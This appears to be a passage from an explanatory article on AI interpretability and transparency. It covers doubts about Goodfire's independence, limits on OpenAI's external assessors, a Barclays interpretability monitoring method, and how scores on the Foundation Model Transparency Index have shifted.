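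Goodfire's independence is also open to question. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, which is backed by OpenAI's rival Anthropic. Mowshowitz writes that Goodfire reportedly turned the offer down. That counts somewhat in its favour, but outsiders will still need enough detail to check its conclusions.

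Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, also criticised the wider programme. She told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the assessors have very narrow access and that none of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards for embedded evaluations yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors therefore lack agreed rules for access as well as agreed metrics for interpretability, and a good metric won't help them if they can't access the relevant model or data.

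Interest in interpretability extends beyond AI companies. In *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability* (Cesa and Cardona Castellanos, 2026), a Risk.net podcast from October, two quantitative analysts from Barclays discuss their method for monitoring AI with mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings. Banks have long had to check the models they rely on, so they are a natural place to try such methods. Developing a method, however, does not show that it catches errors other checks would miss.

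### An index that scores disclosure

The Foundation Model Transparency Index offers the best evidence on whether public scoring changes what companies do, though it measures disclosure, not how well anyone understands a network. In the 2025 edition, 34 of the 100 indicators cover the resources that go into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover its use and effects.

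Companies responded to the index at first. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, and companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. This was partly because Stanford's researchers had begun asking companies to submit reports instead of relying on public information. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* mentions that the EU AI Act's transparency requirements for general-purpose models also drew on the index's first edition.

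The average fell back to 40 in 2025, partly because less open companies joined the list. Scores also fell for companies already on it, by 29 points for Meta, 37 for Mistral and 14 for OpenAI. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the criteria had become stricter, but some companies also disclosed less. AI21 Labs, for example, reported its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

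A high score on the index is weak evidence that people can see how a model works. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek averaged 30. Yet these three low scorers all release model weights, which let researchers run ablations and look for circuits. Much of the research on language models' internals uses Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. Open weights count for only one of the index's 100 indicators, and no indicator measures whether anyone has explained what the weights do.

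Companies would probably face the same incentives under an index of interpretability. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle of the 2025 ranking, and the index's researchers suggest that large companies want to avoid very low scores but have little reason to aim for very high ones. Interpretability scores would also be harder to raise, because a company would first have to find out how its models work, whereas it can improve a disclosure score by publishing something it already knows.
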